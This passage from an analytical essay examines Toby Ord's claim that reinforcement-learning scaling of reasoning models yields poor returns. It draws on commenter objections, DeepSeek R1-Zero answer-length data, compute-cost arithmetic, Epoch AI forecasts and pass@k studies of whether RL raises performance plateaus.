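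Ord also tried to explain why RL had worked so well despite these problems. His best guess was that the shortage of information makes a model's gains narrower, so RL makes the model very good at the tasks the developer chose but brings fewer of the unplanned improvements in other areas that came with pre-training.

His September hypothesis fits poorly with how he used the argument in October. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* he wrote that the poor scaling of RL "fits with" its information inefficiency. But the o1 and o3 plots show scores in competition mathematics, the kind of task the developers trained for. If the hypothesis is right, the shortage should matter least on those tasks.

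### A constant handicap and a changing one

A commenter on LessWrong, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, raised a more basic objection. Suppose that pre-training with compute C gives a score of a + b log₁₀ C, and that RL works the same way except that it needs 10,000 times as much compute. Its score is then

a + b log₁₀(C/10,000) = a − 4b + b log₁₀ C

Because the handicap is a constant factor, it shifts the line without changing its slope, b. If b is 15 points, RL would score 60 points lower at any given level of compute but would still gain 15 points from each tenfold increase. RL has a shallower slope only if the handicap grows during training.

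In an older experiment that illustrates the difference, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023, *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*) trained small networks by RL to label handwritten digits. They varied the "horizon", roughly the number of earlier actions that share the credit for a reward, from 1 to 256. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient in the formula relating the best model size to training compute and did not change the exponent, so the line shifted on logarithmic axes but kept its slope. Another exponent seemed to fall as the horizon grew, but they attributed this to networks that had not trained for long enough. The experiment concerns model size rather than scores, and each run kept its horizon fixed, so it supports Jacob's reasoning only by analogy.

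Ord accepted the objection, replying that he had loosely connected two effects that both looked very large, and that the theory had the wrong shape to explain everything he saw in the plots. His preprint still includes the October sentence without the qualification from the thread.

The information argument compares RL with pre-training, so the gap to be explained is also larger than the one between the o1 panels. Ord estimates that inference needs 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pre-training for the same gain. RL needs twice as many as inference, and so three times as many as pre-training.

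### Answers that grow during training

Jacob suggested three ways the handicap might grow, and thought longer answers were the clearest. Ord then worked out how much they could explain.

Suppose that each training step uses the same number of attempts, and that the average length of an answer is proportional to the number of steps so far. Step 1,000 then costs ten times as much as step 100. The total compute after n steps is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n, which is close to n²/2 for large n. A developer who spends 100 times as much compute therefore gets only 10 times as many steps. If the score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in steps, then

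score = a + b log₁₀ n = a′ + (b/2) log₁₀ C

where a′ is another constant. The slope against compute is half the slope against steps. This is also where the information argument becomes relevant again. With at most one bit per attempt, the total information grows in proportion to n, and so only as the square root of compute.

Jacob gave the general rule. If answer length grows as n to the power k, where n is the number of steps, compute grows as n to the power k + 1, and the slope is divided by k + 1. If answers stay the same length (k = 0), the slope doesn't change. If length grows as the square root of the number of steps (k = ½), the slope falls by a third.

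Ord noted that growth in answer length could account exactly for the gap between the o1 panels if inference scaled as well as pre-training. He estimates that it scales less well, in which case longer answers explain a factor of two of the threefold gap and leave a factor of 1.5 unexplained. He also warned that the calculation rests on a couple of large assumptions. One, which the derivation doesn't justify, is that a tenfold increase in RL steps would raise the score as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

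### The lengths in DeepSeek's run

Ord took the idea of steady growth from a chart in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models. The chart shows the average length of R1-Zero's answers during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL directly from its base model, without first having it imitate worked solutions, and rewarded correct answers and the right format but not length. As Ord reads the chart, the average answer still grew roughly linearly, from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps.

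Each of these steps is one update of the model, based on 512 answers (16 to each of 32 questions). He calls the steps "episodes", a word that usually means single attempts, but this doesn't affect his derivation because the number of answers per step stayed the same.

The starting length does affect it. R1-Zero's answers were already 500 tokens long when training began, so their length was not proportional to the number of steps. By Ord's figures, the average length at step n was about 500 + 1.06n tokens, and adding up the tokens gives the compute for any number of steps. The table shows the results, which neither Ord nor Jacob calculated. The last row assumes that length keeps growing at the same rate.

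| Steps | Increase in compute | Orders of magnitude of compute | Slope left, compared with constant length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 800 | 17-fold | 1.23 | 81% |
| 800 to 8,000 | 51-fold | 1.71 | 58% |
| 8,000 to 80,000 | 91-fold | 1.96 | 51% |

The last tenfold increase in R1-Zero's steps thus took about 51 times as much compute, where Ord's simple rule gives 100. The slope falls by a factor of 1.7 over that stretch, and by much less before it. If longer answers were the main cause of the lower returns, a training curve should start out fairly steep and flatten as the answers grow. But Ord reads the plot from the o3 launch as roughly straight over four orders of magnitude. The S-curve could be hiding the bend, or the answers could already have been long at the first point on the plot. OpenAI has not published the lengths, so this explanation remains a conjecture for o1 and o3.

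The growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers was also partly DeepSeek's choice. The company cut off answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit. Answer length and performance both jumped at that point, and training continued to step 10,400. A developer who keeps answers short can therefore save some compute, but may lose some of the improvement.

Jacob mentioned controlling answer length as a possible remedy, but said developers have less reason to bother while good problems are scarcer than compute. Length can also level off. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two runs with capped answers in which length settled at about 5,000 and 9,000 tokens. After that, each step uses about the same amount of compute, so growing length no longer makes the slope shallower.

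Answers also don't always get longer during RL training. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), RL on small instruction-tuned models made answers shorter at first, then their length stabilised, while accuracy improved. Directly rewarding length made answers longer but left accuracy about the same. However, the answers in these runs were mostly short and trivial, so the runs are weak evidence about hard mathematics.

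### Success rates and repeated problems

Jacob also pointed to the model's rising accuracy. An attempt can yield a full bit of information only if the model has a 50% chance of success. At 80% the maximum is 0.72 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08, because the outcome is easier to predict.

DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, makes this loss easy to see. It compares each answer's reward with the average for all 16 answers to the same question. If all 16 are correct, the correctness reward doesn't favour any of them, and the compute spent on that question is mostly wasted. With a 90% success rate this happens on about 19% of questions, and with a 99% rate on about 85%. (These percentages assume independent attempts and are not in DeepSeek's paper.)

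Jacob doubted that this is a bigger problem for RL than for pre-training, where a good model also learns little from tokens it can already predict. A developer can replace problems that have become too easy with harder ones. Between success rates of 20% and 80%, the loss is at most 0.28 bits per attempt, which is small compared with an 18-fold increase in length.

At very low success rates, the effect is reversed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that pre-training must first bring a model to a reasonable success rate before RL can do much. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each attempt yields only about 0.01 bits on average. The information per attempt rises as the model improves and peaks at a 50% success rate. On hard problems, this would make the first part of an RL curve steeper with more training, so it can't explain a slope that is shallow from the start.

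Jacob's remaining reason was overfitting. A model trained for longer on the same problems may keep improving on them while learning less and less that helps on a benchmark. R1-Zero went through its training questions 1.6 times. With 100 times as many steps and no new questions, it would have gone through them 160 times.

Developers can avoid this by collecting more problems, which Jacob expected them to do. RL compute started from such a small base that multiplying it was at first cheaper than multiplying the data. As compute becomes the larger expense, spending on data becomes more attractive, and he thought the slope would then recover part of the way towards that of pre-training. He guessed that RL would end up needing 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, compared with Ord's figure of 3 times, and that the gap could be even smaller if answer length were fixed.

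Combined with Ord's figure of 1.5 for inference, Jacob's guess implies that RL would need as many orders of magnitude as inference, or up to a third more, though Jacob did not make this comparison himself. Most of the gap in the o1 panels would then be due to the RL recipe. But his guess is a forecast about better-supplied training runs, and he offered no measurements to support it.

### What the bits are worth

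Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful each bit is. Another commenter in the thread observed that RL may have supplied roughly a millionth of the information in o3's parameters, yet o3 is clearly much better than GPT-4o, even allowing for its longer thinking.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, tries to explain how RL works when it provides so little information. RL often produces large gains in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes noticeable ones in ten, though ten steps of the size DeepSeek used would provide at most 5,120 bits. The post suggests this is possible because those bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in pre-training concerns the wording of text, which is noise to a model learning to solve problems.

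The post's best evidence is a comparison of RL with supervised training on a model's own successful answers. Supervised training gets a signal from every token, so it should work far better than RL if the bit-counting view is correct. According to the post, it does worse in practice, though the post gives no data. If the claim is right, bits per token are a poor guide even to which of two training methods works better.

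*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* still accepts that the shortage limits what RL can do. A few bits of relevant information can make a small, precise change to a strong base model, but they couldn't teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore add "mid-training" on text that resembles the target tasks, so that RL has less to change. This suggests returns could diminish as RL moves a model further from its base, though the post doesn't estimate a slope.

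Researchers are also trying to get more information out of each attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, although the attempt may contain many separate decisions. *EPIG-Tree* (Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi, 2026) branches an attempt at selected points and compares the continuations. It chooses the points where another branch would most improve the estimate of how to change the model, relative to the compute it requires. The estimates became more accurate in all nine simulated environments with continuous control and frequent rewards. For language models, the paper reports better estimates only with the model's parameters held fixed, so it has not shown that training itself scales better.

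Jacob's distinction applies to such methods too. Getting ten useful signals from every attempt, however long, would shift the RL curve left by a constant factor. The number of signals per attempt would have to grow with the length of the answers to undo the flattening that longer answers cause.

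## Ord's case that affordable RL scaling is nearly used up

Even with a shallow slope, a developer will scale RL if a tenfold increase in RL compute costs little, even if ten times as much inference would raise the score twice as much. Ord thinks this was the case for o1 and o3, and that companies "effectively got those early gains from RL-training for free". He argues that these cheap increases are almost over. His argument about the cost of the next tenfold increase needs only simple arithmetic, but his argument about how far RL would have to grow to produce a large jump in capability depends on his slopes and some rougher estimates.

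### What the next tenfold increase costs

Suppose a developer uses r units of compute for RL for every unit it uses for pre-training. If it multiplies RL by ten and leaves pre-training alone, its total training compute grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r)/(1 + r)

| RL compute before, relative to pre-training | RL compute after | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1-fold |
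| 10% | 100% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 10 times | 5.5-fold |
| 10 times | 100 times | 9.2-fold |

Ord gives the first and third rows and says that beyond them the cost rises by basically the full tenfold. The other two rows follow from the same formula. By his rule, each row improves the model as much as letting it write about 3 times as many tokens. In the first row, Ord uses illustrative shares for the step from o1 to o3, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real ones.

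In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its model Grok 4 with a video that included a chart of the compute used for pre-training and RL. Ord reads the chart as suggesting that RL had caught up with pre-training. The chart has no numbers, so this reading is rough, but his point doesn't need much precision. If xAI used half as much compute for RL as for pre-training, a further tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply its total training compute by 4. If it used twice as much, the factor would be 7. Writing in November 2025, Ord thought RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite caught up with pre-training but was probably close.

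Equal compute may also hide unequal costs. Much of an RL run consists of generating text, which keeps the chips less busy than pre-training does. In an analysis of AI companies' research spending, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in RL and 15–35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation costs twice as much in RL. A developer with equal compute in both stages would then already spend two thirds of its training money on RL, and the next tenfold increase would multiply its bill by 7 instead of 5.5. (This last step is not Epoch AI's, and its ranges are modelling assumptions.)

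Ord estimates that developers had already increased RL compute about 1,000,000-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They can't repeat this, because once RL costs as much as pre-training, another 1,000,000-fold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to 1,000,000.

### A million-fold increase for one GPT-sized jump

Ord judges what such an increase would be worth by comparing it with pre-training, where OpenAI used about 100 times more compute for each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. He first converts this factor of 100 into inference, using Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) and Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). By Ord's account, both papers estimate that it takes roughly 1,000 times more inference, or three orders of magnitude, to match 100 times more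 training. The o1 and o3 plots suggest that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation would take six orders of magnitude, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips in its Colossus data centre. Ord calculates that to get a GPT-sized jump through RL alone, xAI would have to replace each chip with five new data centres the size of Colossus, then use five years of the world's electricity production to train the model.

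He calls the conversion an educated guess, and small changes to its inputs have very large effects. If one order of magnitude of pre-training is worth i orders of inference, and one of inference is worth s orders of RL, the required increase in RL is

10^(2 × i × s)

Ord sets i at 1.5 and s, the slope ratio, at 2. But his readings of the o1 panels give a slope ratio of about 1.8, which reduces the answer to about 250,000. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of the essay, he put the figure at 100,000 times current total training compute. The answer depends just as much on i as on s, and one of the two sources for i is a study of board games.

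Jacob, the LessWrong commenter, guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pre-training, while Ord assumes 3 times as many. The table shows what each assumption implies for a GPT-sized jump. The last column scales Ord's figure of five years of electricity in proportion.

| Assumption | Orders of magnitude of RL | Increase in RL compute | World electricity production |
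|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 6 | 1,000,000-fold | 5 years |
| Slope ratio of 1.8 | 5.4 | 250,000-fold | 15 months |
| Jacob's guess, upper end | 4 | 10,000-fold | 18 days |
| Jacob's guess, lower end | 3 | 1,000-fold | 2 days |

Even the lowest figure, a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute, is out of reach for now. If RL and pre-training start with equal compute, that increase multiplies total training compute by about 500. But it would still be far easier to achieve than the increase Ord describes, which he says no developer can manage in the foreseeable future.

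The estimate also assumes that pre-training compute stays fixed while RL compute grows, but a developer could scale both. Suppose that pre-training still improves models as much as it did up to GPT-4, and that the two gains add. If a tenfold increase in pre-training compute improves performance by b, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds b/3 by Ord's figures, so scaling both tenfold adds 4b/3. A GPT-sized jump is a gain of 2b, which would take 100 times more compute with pre-training alone. Scaling both would take 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times, more total training compute.

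On the same assumptions, the best use of a fixed training budget is one unit of RL for every three of pre-training. A developer using equal amounts would already be putting too much into RL, and should put its next increase into pre-training. Ord does not make these calculations, and the gains from RL and pre-training may not add so neatly. He concludes that developers may be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The calculations show that this conclusion depends as much on his belief that pre-training had "stalled" before companies turned to RL as it does on the slopes.

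### A slowdown that doesn't depend on the slopes

Josh You made a related forecast for Epoch AI in May 2025, five months before Ord's essay, without comparing RL with inference. He started from the tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon match the compute used in the largest existing training runs. After that it could grow only as fast as those runs, which was about fourfold per year.

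The date depends on how much room RL had left, which Josh You had to estimate from other models. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10^23, at a cost of around $1 million, and that of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra about 10^23. You also cites a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which said that every company was still spending little on RL, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions. You concluded that RL training for o1 and probably o3 still used less compute than the largest training runs, but not by many orders of magnitude, and that RL might catch up within about a year.

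The arithmetic supports Josh You's projection if R1 is a fair guide to OpenAI's models. R1's RL stage used about 170 times less compute than a run of 10^26 operations. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000-fold a year. The frontier grows fourfold a year, so the gap would shrink 250-fold a year and close in about 11 months. Four months is within You's range of three to five months per tenfold increase. However, he had only one such increase to go by, and he makes his projection conditional on that growth continuing.

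After convergence, RL compute grows by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year instead of 3. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, the yearly gain from scaling RL falls by 80%. The slope of the line doesn't affect this percentage, because it changes the gains before and after convergence by the same proportion. This part of the case for a slowdown would hold even if Ord had misread the o1 plots.

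You was more cautious about overall progress, writing that it "may slow down" after convergence. He listed reasons why RL might stall earlier, such as a shortage of suitable problems or the cost of the many experiments needed to find a training method that works. But he allowed that better data and algorithms might account for most of the progress so far, in which case models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows.

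If training compute grows fourfold a year, Ord's million-fold increase would take about ten years, and Jacob's would take between five and seven. Training runs may not keep growing that fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest runs grow at the 2.5-fold rate, Ord's increase would take 15 years and Jacob's 7.5 to 10. A company can exceed that rate for a while by giving a larger share of its chips to one run.

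### What Ord expected, and when

Ord's statements about timing became milder over the following months. In the October essay, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from another tenfold increase in RL, before cheap RL-scaling ended. In the preprint, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase. He also ended the October essay by saying that AI companies "may have lost" the ability to turn compute into intelligence effectively. A LessWrong commenter objected that lines like this made it sound as if progress would slow down in a few years, and Ord agreed that the sentence was a bit stronger than he had intended. In the preprint, he wrote that companies "may be losing" this ability.

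In February 2026, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Ord whether steady progress through the end of the year would be evidence of a new S-curve, meaning a new source of improvement on top of the existing ones. Ord replied that he expected a slight slowdown in 2026, perhaps not much, and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then tenfold again, because OpenAI had already used ten times more compute to pre-train GPT-4.5, its large model of early 2025.

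If RL starts at 10% of pre-training compute, two tenfold increases in RL compute raise total training compute from 1.1 to 11 times the pre-training amount. The total grows tenfold, so the resulting run is about as large as one OpenAI had already paid for. A third tenfold increase in RL compute would raise the total to 101 times the pre-training amount.

Ord also named several things that could hide a slowdown. Companies were about to receive a large amount of new computing hardware, and research and engineering could improve the models in other ways. Scores on benchmarks that don't adjust for cost could keep rising because developers spent more on inference. He gave the example of time horizons, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses to express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. He also thought benchmark scores now overstated progress on untested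 tasks, since RL mostly improves performance on the checkable tasks that companies train on.

### How large RL has become

Outsiders still know little about how much of the training budget goes to RL at the leading companies. In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that these companies were generally spending little on RL compared with pre-training. Seven months later its writers Kourabi and Patel (2026) described the companies as "laser focused" on scaling RL compute and credited that scaling with major gains in capability. These accounts are consistent with Ord and You's view that RL was growing fast from a small base, but SemiAnalysis did not say in either one how close RL has come to pre-training.

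*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the vendor Digital Applied, gives the clearest report of a developer using more compute on RL than went into pre-training the base model. It says that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, disclosed doing so for its model Composer 1.5. The report's headline claim is that this is now true at frontier laboratories generally, but one specialised coding model is poor evidence for that. A company that builds on a small base model can match its pre-training compute with a modest amount of RL, while a company with an enormous base model may still be able to scale up RL a lot at little extra cost.

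### Progress in 2026

The best available record of the overall pace of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the highest score rose at a steady 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL.

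By September 2026 this pace had not dropped. o3 scored 147 in April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 according to Bogaart and colleagues, who wrote after Epoch AI had changed its scoring method. The average gain from o3 to Astra was therefore about 14 or 16 points a year, depending on the score used. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. That is five points above Astra's 169, a gain that would take about four months at the usual rate but took two. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but "just one data point".

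Taken at face value, this is slight evidence against Ord, who had expected at least a small slowdown in 2026. It is barely evidence against his main forecast, which was for 2027 and later. It would be stronger evidence against the idea that progress slows once RL catches up with pre-training, but nobody outside the companies knows whether RL has caught up.

The index also can't show which kind of compute produced the gains, and in 2026 there is a strong rival explanation. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements of its base models' log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it didn't see in training, so lower is better. Because these measurements are of base models, they leave out whatever RL adds afterwards.

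*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The new yearly fall is nearly twice the difference between those two models.

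The flat part of the curve supports what Ord said about the past. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's base models hardly improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period must then have come from later training and the move to reasoning models. The steep part fits Ord's broader conclusion less well. If pre-training is improving models again, training compute can keep growing even after affordable RL scaling runs out, and no developer has to choose the option that the million-fold estimate describes.

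It is unclear how much can be concluded from the steep part of the curve. According to thezvi, Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, which comes from the company's own code. A lower log-perplexity also doesn't have to come from more compute. In a footnote reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

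Automation may be speeding up research elsewhere too. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports METR's estimate that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Faster research could raise the index through better algorithms even if each tenfold increase in RL compute helped as little as Ord thinks. The index also doesn't hold the number of tokens fixed, so some of its rise may come from the inference scaling he predicted.

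A direct test would compare models that differ only in their RL, at equal numbers of tokens. Composer 1.5 is a promising candidate, because Digital Applied reports that Cursor scaled its RL 20-fold on the same base model as its predecessor. Ord's rule predicts that the extra RL would let it match its predecessor's scores with about 4.5 times fewer tokens.

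## The opposing case that RL raises what longer thinking can reach

By Ord's rule, Composer 1.5's predecessor should also be able to match it by writing about 4.5 times as many tokens. That works only if the older model keeps improving as it writes more. The first commenter under the LessWrong copy of *How Well Does RL Scale?* argues that at some point it won't. According to the commenter, Ord compares the two kinds of scaling on the part of the S-curve where extra inference still helps. Further along, the inference curve levels off, and RL training raises the level it reaches.

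If this is right, Ord's exchange rate leaves out the main reason for doing RL, which is to reach results that an existing model couldn't reach even with a massive increase in inference. The commenter agrees that a developer usually shouldn't pay for RL to get results that an existing model can already reach by thinking longer, though doing so may be worthwhile if enough people use the model.

### Equal slopes and different plateaus

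Two invented models illustrate the argument. Both gain 30 points per order of magnitude of inference compute, the slope Ord reads from the o1 plot. The newer model has had ten times as much RL, and as Ord's rule predicts, it needs 3.2 times fewer tokens to match the older model's scores. But the older model stops improving at 60% and the newer one at 90%. (Real curves would bend gradually.)

| Inference compute per answer | Older model | Newer model |
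|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 3.2 | 35% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 65% |
| 32 | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 60% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 90% |

At scores between 35% and 60%, the gap between the models is 3.2-fold throughout, so in that range ten times more RL is worth 3.2 times more inference. This equivalence doesn't hold at a score of 70%, which the older model can't reach with any number of tokens. That limit can't be seen in slopes measured below 60%.

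Ord accepts that some inference curves level off below 80%, but he doesn't estimate how far RL moves the plateau. As an example, the commenter says GPT-5 is significantly better than GPT-4 when both use a great deal of inference. Those models differ in more than their RL, though OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting text over that period. The commenter cites no test of both models at the same large inference budget, admits that the size of the effect is unclear, and is confident only that the first small amount of RL raised the plateau.

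Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar curve in Redwood Research's essay, but he measures the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of a benchmark score. He expects this length to grow in proportion to spending at first and then level off, with more capable models getting further before it does. His charts also use invented data. In a footnote he adds that task length may still rise slowly after that point. On tasks that are easy to check, he thinks doubling it might take eight times as much inference.

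Ord replied that he, too, had suspected that a model with extra RL would do better than its predecessor at every level of spending. But in METR's data on cost and task length, he found that this was true only in comparison with o1-preview. The curves of OpenAI's other models crossed, so which model was cheaper depended on the length of the task. Greenblatt objected that these curves show what happens when a tester cuts an agent off early, which is unfair to an agent that completes important parts of its work near the end. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best result a model could get at each cost.

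The plateau argument can hold even if the crossings are real, because a newer model can score lower on a small budget and still score higher on a large one. The crossings would be a bigger problem for Ord's token comparisons, which assume that more RL moves the whole curve to the left without changing its shape.

### The pretrained Grok 4

The commenter also applied Ord's rule to Grok 4, which probably had at least 10,000 times as much RL as its "pure pretrained version". The rule equates 10,000 times more RL with 100 times more inference, so the commenter asked whether the pretrained version would perform as well as Grok 4 if it ran for 100 times as long, or for ten times as long in ten parallel copies. The commenter clearly doubted it, and Ord's reply didn't address the question directly.

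Ord's rule doesn't cover the question as literally asked, because the rule is about multiples of RL compute and the pretrained model has had none. But the commenter was equally willing to use any earlier version with 10,000 times less RL, and the plot from the o3 launch includes one. The earliest o1 point scores about 26% on AIME, with a ten-thousandth of the RL compute used for the o3 point that scores 88%. On Ord's slopes, that early o1 would score about 86% if it used 100 times as many tokens.

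An early version of the model probably couldn't use 100 times more tokens in a single answer. R1-Zero's answers averaged 500 tokens at the start of RL training, and 100 times that is 50,000, more than five times their average length after 8,000 steps. A more realistic way to use 100 times more inference on a model with little or no RL is to ask it for many separate answers, and researchers have measured how well this works.

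### Repeated sampling from a base model

For repeated sampling, the idea of a plateau needs some care. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

which approaches 100% as k grows, unless p is exactly zero. A problem that a model solves once in a billion attempts is therefore out of reach in practice but not in principle. The useful comparison is between pass@k scores at some large but finite k, before and after RL.

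*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings from 2025 that seem to conflict. Yue and colleagues found that RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for large k below the base model's. This suggests that RL mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged RL training increased the range of problems a model could solve, as the plateau argument predicts.

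Cheng and colleagues looked for both effects in two fairly small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained each with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second version of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each run had 200 steps of 8,192 answers, or about 1.6 million answers. They compared the models before and after training at up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

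Most often, especially in mathematics, the RL-trained model did better than its base model on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had reported the same result.

On BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection that Qwen's base model rarely solves, RL on mathematics had the opposite effect.

| Qwen on BoxNet | Pass@1 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
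| Base model | 3.8% | 34.0% |
| After RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 51.0% |

With 1,024 attempts each, the trained model solves about 50% more problems than the base model, which is the kind of gap the plateau argument predicts. But the base model's 34.0% with 1,024 attempts is far above the trained model's 9.9% with one, so extra inference can more than replace this amount of RL if the user only needs to match 9.9% and can recognise a correct answer.

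The other results show that the effect depends heavily on circumstances. Gemma also solved more BoxNet problems in 1,024 attempts after RL on mathematics, though its pass@1 fell. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, the two versions of Qwen, which differed only in the added coding problems, moved in opposite directions at 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large gains mostly appear where the base model solves few problems. That favours the plateau argument, because its proponents care most about tasks that earlier models could hardly do.

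Both models are much smaller than Grok 4 or o3, so the commenter's question about Grok can't be answered from these numbers. A general answer probably doesn't exist, because a base model given many attempts can overtake its RL-trained version on familiar mathematics but fall well behind it on a task where the base model rarely succeeds.

### New methods or rarer ones

Cheng and colleagues also examined whether RL had given Qwen new ways of solving problems. They had the model answer each of 240 questions from six benchmarks 16 times before RL on mathematics and 16 times after, and used a language model to identify the approach in each answer. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question,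 all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the list it searches.

A base model may already be able to use an approach that doesn't appear in 16 of its answers. If it uses the approach 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 independent answers will include it. The experiment therefore shows that RL changed how often the model used different approaches, but not that RL taught it new ones.

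For the plateau argument, this may not matter much. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that RL can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often it picks each strategy. Suppose that RL stops the model from picking any valid strategy on 10% of a benchmark's problems, and that the base model picks a valid one more than 0.36% of the time on all but 2.5% of the problems. If a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer, the base model's pass@1,024 is then over 5 points higher than the trained model's, even if RL greatly improved pass@1. (The percentages are an example worked out from their theorem.)

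In the opposite case, RL makes a rare but valid strategy more common. If this raises the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts rises from about 1% to almost 100%. RL would have greatly raised the practical plateau, even though the base model could already solve the problem in principle.

### Tasks with no checker

Pass@k assumes a perfect way of picking out the correct attempt. On some tests it also rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely may hit the right answer by chance more often than a trained model that keeps repeating the same mistake. Luck could therefore explain some of the base models' advantage at large k on mathematics tests with short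 numerical answers.

A user without a checker gets much less from repeated sampling. If 3 of a base model's 1,024 answers are right, a majority vote will almost never choose the right answer. For a legal argument or a business plan, somebody would have to read all the drafts, so the quality of a single attempt matters most, and pass@k is no guide to that. Researchers can't calculate pass@k for these tasks anyway, because they have no agreed way to count an attempt as correct. The results also don't show that RL would help with such tasks, since RL with checkable answers needs a checker too.

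Long tasks are a problem for repeated sampling even if a checker exists. In an essay mentioned in Tremlett and Ord's thread, Ord proposed that AI agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. To see what this implies for RL, consider steps instead of minutes. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, more RL raises this to 99%, and one mistake ruins the attempt.

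| Length of task | Average attempts needed at 90% per step | Average attempts needed at 99% per step | Inference the extra RL saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6-fold |
| 100 steps | 38,000 | 2.7 | 14,000-fold |

So the same RL training is worth 2.6 times more inference on the short task and 14,000 times more on the long one. An exchange rate measured on short problems would be badly wrong for long ones. Ord doesn't draw this conclusion from his model, which probably exaggerates the effect because agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. In the same thread, he recommends an analysis by Gus Hamilton that finds an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on.

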